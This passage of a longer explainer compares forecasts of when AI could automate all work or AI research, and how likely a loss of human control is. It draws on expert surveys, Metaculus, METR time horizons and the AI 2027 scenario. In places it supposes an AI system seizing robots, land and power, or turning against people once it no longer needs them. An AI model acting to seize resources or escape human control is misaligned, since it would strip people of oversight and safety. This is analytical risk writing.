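Speed does make the answer more important. If two countries could both double their output every year and one started two years earlier, that country would have four times the other's production and could turn much of it into weapons. Binder shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry that governments would no longer need their citizens, but he thinks what happens next is a political question, because the same machines could build drones or hospitals.

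Fast growth would also leave less time to correct a mistake. But the first doubling would probably take several years, during which the new factories would depend on land, electricity and machine tools that people already owned. An AI system trying to take the robots for itself would have to gain control of those things, or of their owners, before it could benefit from compound growth. If it had already done so, it would control a slow-growing economy too.

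## What experts forecast and how far forecasts can be trusted

Researchers who estimated how fast an automated economy could grow mostly assumed that machines could already do every job. Thousands of people have forecast when AI might reach that point, but their forecasts cover different events: machines matching people at most mental work, AI taking over AI research, machines becoming able to do every job, and people losing control.

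Most published forecasts are about the first two. Very few people have forecast when machines could reproduce physically, and the forecasts of the two who debated it, Cotra and Lee, were decades apart. People who forecast a loss of control often don't say whether machines would seize it or people would hand it over.

### The main forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). In September 2026, AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest round of its long-running survey of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project is the small group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. Metaculus is a website where anyone can register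 a forecast.

| Source | Date of answers | Who answered | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | The project's forecasters | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | About 1,800 users | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns a video game | Median August 2028 |
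| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | About 1,900 users | One system passes a longer conversation test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as defined below | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
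| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation | Median 2098 |

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

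The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely this was, and the median expert said 80 percent. It then asked for a date, assuming this happened, and the experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the probability is only about 40 percent by 2050 and reaches 50 percent around 2057. These two figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

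Machines could meet this definition and still be unable to unload a truck. The AI Impacts question sets a higher bar because it covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet its forecast date is earlier, 2042 instead of 2050, even though its respondents answered 16 months before the others and had seen less progress. Differences in definition therefore can't explain the whole spread.

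The experts on the institute's panel also disagree with one another. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why "all tasks" comes 56 years before "all occupations"

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

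An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the researchers put it 56 years later. The gap had already appeared in the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), where the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time businesses need to adopt AI. That explanation doesn't fit the survey, which asks when occupations become *automatable* and tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

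AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, though Portfolio reports that wording and definitions may explain part of it. The word "task" may make people think of the short, well-defined problems that AI already handles well, while "occupation" may make them think of a surgeon or a nursery teacher. The people who answered about occupations had also just considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

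Many researchers probably have no settled view of when machines will be able to do everything, so they form one when asked, and their answer depends on what the question makes them think of. Neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much weight as a forecast.

Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative. The median forecast for "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The researchers may still be wrong about the date, but recent progress has clearly surprised many of them.

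### When AI might take over AI research

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones on the way to superintelligence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher could also take over the rest of AI research.

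The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier that summer. Then in November, as thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the project's forecasters said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had previously been around 2030.

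The biggest reason for the November change was METR's report on Anthropic, which gave a very uncertain estimate that progress there had doubled in speed. Several prominent people have since shortened their timelines, but they are partly reacting to the same estimate, so their changes aren't independent confirmation.

A rough calculation shows how much these dates depend on judgment. Kokotajlo assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. In May 2026, the best measured figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes. It would have to double a little over nine times to reach 2,000 hours. That would happen in mid-2029 if it doubles every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubles every seven. Kokotajlo's own date was earlier, partly because his model lets AI speed up its own development. He had previously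 required three-year tasks, but reduced the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Academic researchers tend to be more sceptical. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but those in universities doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading companies did.

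Researchers at AI companies see unreleased models and internal data, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join these companies, so some of the researchers' optimism about progress may predate the evidence they see there.

### Forecasts about losing control

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to Portfolio, the median answer in December 2024 was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The average was higher, at 18.3 percent, because some people gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher.

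The general version of the question specifies neither a deadline nor a cause. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could give the same answer as one who fears that machines will seize power. The answers therefore show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not how many expect machines to displace human control.

The wording of the question also affects these forecasts. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI, depending on the wording. The share was highest when the question asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Mentioning a cause seems to have made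 the catastrophe easier to imagine.

Other groups give much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent, while the superforecasters' median was about 0.4 percent. Months of discussion between the two groups did little to close the gap. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats the 3 percent figure.

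IDM's headline comes from a different study, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a financial threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. The study is useful for ranking near-term harms, but many of the catastrophes it counts would leave people fully in control.

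The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is the closest thing to an official assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concludes that current systems lack the abilities this would require but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also describes wide disagreement about how likely this is and does not settle on a probability. The report predates the intrusion into Hugging Face by five months, so its assessment of current systems needs updating.

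Individual AI researchers have given much higher figures since then. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent, without giving a period in the statement cited.
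- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because Williams's is for a world in which governments and companies do nothing. He might give a much lower one for the world he expects.

In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, according to thezvi, Christiano thought a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and Lifland was very worried that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean something like gradual disempowerment. The complaint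 is reasonable because AI could plausibly take over long before it could survive without people.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* contains one of the few published forecasts that connect displacement with physical independence. In its bad outcome, AI moves against people once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them, possibly as early as 2030. The post describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, so slower progress is more likely by its own estimate. The scenario would also require robots and chip factories to multiply much faster than Binder estimates they could, starting from today's industry.

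### What AI systems can do now

The most quoted measure of general ability is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50 percent horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon as only 27 minutes. The shorter figure is probably the better guide for work where failure has serious consequences.

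METR's early data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. By January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, though its writer expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

It has become hard to tell whether this slowdown has happened. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs enough long tasks that the model fails. If the set had only ten tasks longer than 16 hours and a model solved seven of them, one more lucky success could move the estimate by many hours. METR's range for Opus 4.5 already extended beyond 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise.

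foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve and not worry about whether the true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That was sensible while METR could measure each new model. Once the latest results are only lower limits, the slope becomes uncertain too.

Other tests have become too easy. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering.

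AI systems have done much worse at long projects without a clear score. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reported that AI was still failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. A computer can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but a client may want a product that fits unstated preferences, which is hard to practise for. The agents that Kirgis and co-authors tested had a similar weakness. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the papers they produced.

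The freelance result is over half a year old, and newer models would probably do better. MIT FutureTech cites evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years, although it presents its own research as overturning that view. If METR's pattern holds for freelance work, we can infer little about the failure rate in 2029 from a 95 percent failure rate today. For now, there is good evidence that machines outperform people at many mental tasks with checkable answers, but not that they do so at most jobs taken as a whole.

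### Forecasts that were too early and forecasts that were too late

Researchers have predicted human-level machines since the field began. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In the paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

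These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but only weak evidence that the event will never happen. A computer did eventually beat the world chess champion, though later than Simon and Newell predicted.

People have also underestimated the difference between doing a task and doing a job. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, who do much more than read scans. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* lists a more recent prediction by Hinton that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2030.

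The American public expected high-level machine intelligence even sooner than the experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which Americans gave a 50 percent chance that it would exist by 2026. That year is almost over, and few AI researchers would say it exists, but a single miss doesn't refute a 50 percent forecast. In another survey from around 2018, the median AI expert said 2061, which now looks late to many people in the field.

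Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance, and experts about a 9 percent chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The same thing nearly happened again in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest METR horizon, at 80 percent success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. METR had evaluated that model in March, so the experts were wrong mainly about what already existed. Forecasters outside the AI companies will often have this problem,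 because the best models stay private for months.

Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median expert on the same panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it. If the proof stands, this happened about a year after the forecast and 14 years before 2040. The same post describes AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

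These misses show that experts have recently underestimated how quickly AI would progress on well-defined technical tasks, but they don't establish how much to adjust forecasts of full automation, which also depends on robots, repairs and work that nobody has turned into a test.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* finds that most of the best-known forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates during 2023 and 2024, and that several then moved them later over the following year, before the latest shift back to earlier dates. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but someone who moves a date by three years in one month, as Lifland did, may well move it again.

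### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

About 90 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods against common criticisms. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about traits AI Impacts could check, such as where people worked. But people who find the subject important may still have been more willing to answer. The survey probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Fully representing them might have made the forecast dates earlier.

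Smaller surveys need more caution. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent of them thought AGI already existed, and 26.2 percent thought AI could already improve itself recursively. Just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The idea that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years seemed very plausible to 30.4 percent and not at all plausible to 7.8 percent. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* describes what appears to be the same survey, and reports that more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. Even if the 103 people had been a random sample, each percentage could be off by eight or ten points.

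Forecasting organizations also have interests. Good Judgment, which sells the services of human superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to the Forecasting Research Institute describing superforecasters as "bullish" about AI overtaking them. It said a summary had lost the nuance of the full report. Readers can check that claim by comparing the two, regardless of Good Judgment's commercial interest.

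Leaders of AI companies have far more at stake. MIT FutureTech notes that Dario Amodei has predicted AI could be better than nearly everyone at nearly every task soon after 2027. A company that may soon build such a system is attractive to investors. His warnings about danger are harder to explain as salesmanship, because they invite regulation and could frighten customers, though they may still make the product sound powerful. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what such leaders predict, but the panel's record on technical tests makes that weaker evidence against the leaders' predictions than it once seemed.

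Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what such AI would have to do, including automating AI research almost completely and doing nearly all the scientific work that people can do remotely. In August 2026, Anthropic rated none of its own AI research as fully autonomous.
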